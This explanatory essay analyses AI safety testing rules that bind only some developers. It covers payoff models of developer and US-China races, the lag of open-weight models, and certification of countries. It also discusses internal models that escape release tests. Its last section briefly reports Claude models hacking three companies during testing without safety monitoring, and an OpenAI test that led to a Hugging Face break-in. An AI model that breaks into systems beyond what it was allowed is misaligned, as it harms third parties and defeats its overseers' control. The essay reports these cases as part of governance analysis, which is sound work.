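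## What happens when some rivals are not covered?

A mandatory test or a joint commitment protects a careful developer only from the rivals it binds. Some rivals may be in another country or refuse to sign. A test required only before release would also miss any powerful models that covered companies may have but never release.

### When a partial rule is worth having

Suppose a rule binds developer A, and let *q* be the probability that A's decisive rival is uncovered and cuts testing short. A then gets 1 if the rival cuts and 6 if it tests, so its expected payoff is

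6(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 6 − 5*q*.

In a race without rules, both developers cut and A gets 3. A therefore does better under the partial rule as long as *q* is below 0.6.

That limit is high because A loses only 2 when the rule fails, getting 1 instead of 3, and gains 3 when it works. If falling behind ruined A and left it with −3, its expected payoff would be 6 − 9*q*, and *q* would have to be below one-third. If paperwork and waiting reduced A's original payoffs by 1 whatever the rival did, *q* would have to be below 0.4.

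The value of *q* depends partly on which game the developers are in. In the prisoner's dilemma, an uncovered rival cuts even if it knows that A has to test. In the stag hunt, knowing this is enough to make the rival test too, so a law that binds only one developer can lead both to test.

The calculation leaves out the harm that an uncovered rival's product does to other people. Suppose each untested product has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Two untested products carry a 19 percent risk of at least one disaster, and one carries a 10 percent risk, so the public could gain from a partial rule that leaves A worse off. But the rule also moves customers to the developer that cut its tests, so the public gains less if the danger grows with the number of users.

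### How close the uncovered rivals are

American critics of regulation, including Sacks when he objects to mandatory approval, usually have Chinese rivals in mind. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far such models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier.

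The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American law could bind Amazon, so open-weight developers are not necessarily uncovered.

Kimi looked even closer when it launched in October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58.

Other measurements show a somewhat wider gap. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its general index of capabilities. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking abilities of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models and found that the Chinese models were four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

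The measured gap also depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, so the public figures may understate the gap.

A single 30-day review would use up about a third of a 93-day lead. A six-month delay would eliminate the lead on most of these measures, unless the followers slowed down too.

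The closest followers may also take fewer precautions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test of GLM-5.2 by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. The model was only a few months behind leading American models on hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of the hazardous tasks SaferAI gave it. Its developer can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

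### What China requires and what the two governments have agreed

A developer outside American law may still face rules elsewhere. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to complete a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. The accompanying standards deal mainly with forbidden content and much less with weapons or loss of control. The rules exempt developers that don't serve the public in mainland China, including those that use a model only internally. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, which could extend to work before release.

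A Chinese test would lower *q* for an American developer only if it covered the same dangers and the American developer could believe the result. So far the two governments have agreed on little that would help. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that President Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September while Trump resisted curbs. Two days later Trump told reporters that the United States should not combine its AI efforts with China's, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

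On the same day, the governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* noted that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued its new working groups. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported both Trump's refusal and the White House Accord, which no Chinese company has signed.

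The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

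An incident channel can warn a government after something has gone wrong. It doesn't tell an American developer whether Moonshot tested its next model.

### The race between states as a game

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose careful or accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first receives *F*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *S*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

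Accelerating improves a country's expected prize by

(0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*).

With invented values of 100 for *F*, 20 for *S* and 0.25 for *x*, the improvement is 20. The cost of acceleration then determines which game the countries are playing.

| Each country's expected payoff | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Careful alone | 30 | 10 |
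| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is 10 and a stag hunt when *c* is 30. In the stag hunt, a country still accelerates if its rival does, because it loses the 30 either way. To choose careful development, it has to be more than two-thirds (20/30) sure that its rival will do the same. An evaluator that both countries trusted could give it that confidence. The evaluator could also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by producing evidence of danger that convinced both governments *c* was high.

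Cooperation is harder when AGI is likely to arrive sooner. In a version with many rounds, each country makes one choice and keeps to it until AGI arrives, earning smaller benefits from AI in the meantime. Suppose *c* is 10. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, careful development is stable when it earns a country at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating while its rival stays careful. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 10 more per round.

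Abraham and colleagues list many simplifications. For example, a country that comes second might gain by copying the winner, and China may care more about using AI widely than about building the most advanced models. They also assume that a second accelerating country adds no danger. If a second country raised the harm from 30 to 55, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 10 by staying careful and 5 by joining the race.

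### Are the payoffs of racing wrong?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that advocates of racing have misjudged these payoffs. They model the advocates' view as a prisoner's dilemma, then change it twice. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| | Advocates' view | With the dangers of racing | With a less valuable lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
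| Races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first change reflects dangers that remain even if engineers learn to make AI follow instructions. A government might misuse such a system, or a rival that feared domination might attack before its opponent finished building one. AI could also help a state locate its enemy's nuclear weapons, which would make a first strike more tempting. Laws and treaties take time to negotiate, and safety research takes time too. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

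The second change reflects doubt that coming first would let a country dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think dominance might require a very large lead, which rivals could prevent by stealing a model, sabotaging a data centre or training their own systems on a leader's outputs. Trump's remark implies that the American lead is large and worth protecting. But if the lead is about three months, their argument suggests it offers little security.

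They conclude that racing is no longer a dominant strategy. This is correct in the strict sense, since a country whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or not. But if the rival races, racing gets 1 and holding back gets 0, so a selfish government with any doubt about its rival would still race on these numbers.

Their case also depends on cooperation bringing extra benefits and on a country's own restraint making its rival less likely to race. If the extra benefits raised the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a country would hold back once it was more than half sure that its rival would too. They consider it unrealistic that a rival would be certain to race, and take no position on what to do in that case. They also examine deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced projects, but warn that it could lead to war.

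### Certifying countries instead of companies

A group of covered countries could encourage outsiders to test by controlling access to its market. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whether each country's regulation met minimum standards. National regulators would continue to inspect the companies, which would help keep trade secrets inside the country. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

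Suppose the payoff of 8 for cutting alone comes entirely from sales. If certified countries make up a share *m* of the market, an uncertified developer that cuts testing keeps only 8(1 − *m*). It would get 6 by testing and gaining certification, so testing is better once *m* exceeds one-quarter. But a country might not enforce the ban if it found turning away a cheap product costly. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that let in uncertified products would risk losing its own access.

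Aviation offers a precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the FAA checks whether other countries' regulators meet them. Mexico failed that check in May 2021, and its airlines could not add new flights to the United States until the FAA restored its rating in September 2023.

The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being put on its "grey list" reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. However, North Korea has spent more than a decade on the list of the worst offenders, so exclusion doesn't change every government's behavior.

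AI is harder to stop at a border than an airliner. A company can download an uncertified model and use it to design a product without leaving a trace that a customs officer could find. A country with a large home market and its own chips would also lose less by staying out, and a government that wanted AGI for military power might accept the loss of customers. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and certification would give China a way to regain access by testing its models better, which it can't do now.

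Trager and colleagues would let a small group of countries start their plan and admit others later. But the plan requires agreement on what a model must pass to be considered safe, and it excludes military AI.

### Models that never leave the company

Even a rule that covered every country could miss a developer's most capable models if it applied only to public releases. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that models inside AI companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports his view that the evaluations companies publish may not represent how they actually use their models. OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing while running without the safety monitoring used on public versions.

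A release test can also leave the race between covered developers partly intact. Suppose A and B each finish a model that makes their research 50 percent faster, and both must wait 30 days for test results before releasing it. A uses its model internally from the first day, while B waits for the results. A does 45 days' worth of research in that time and B does 30, so A gains 15 days by not waiting. A longer release test would increase A's gain.

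The main rules and proposals differ widely in how far they reach inside a company.

| Rule or proposal | Does it cover models used only internally? |
|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | No; it reviews models before release |
| MONITOR Act | No; a developer needs approval only to release |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | In part; emergency orders could restrict them |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes; evaluators test before internal use too |
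| Amodei's June proposal | In part; the test depends on computing power, but the government's veto applies to release |
| White House Accord | Yes, but voluntarily; auditors assess controls on training as well as use |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, as far as the company gives them access |
| China's 2023 rules | No |

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, is weaker. It requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not require outside testing of their models.

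Internal models also make it harder to know how close a rival is. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with internal models. Moonshot and its American rivals can't tell how far ahead each other's internal models are. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a registry of specialised AI chips, each with its own identification number. It could help governments find large concentrations of computing power that no evaluator has visited, but it wouldn't show which models were running there or whether anyone had tested them.
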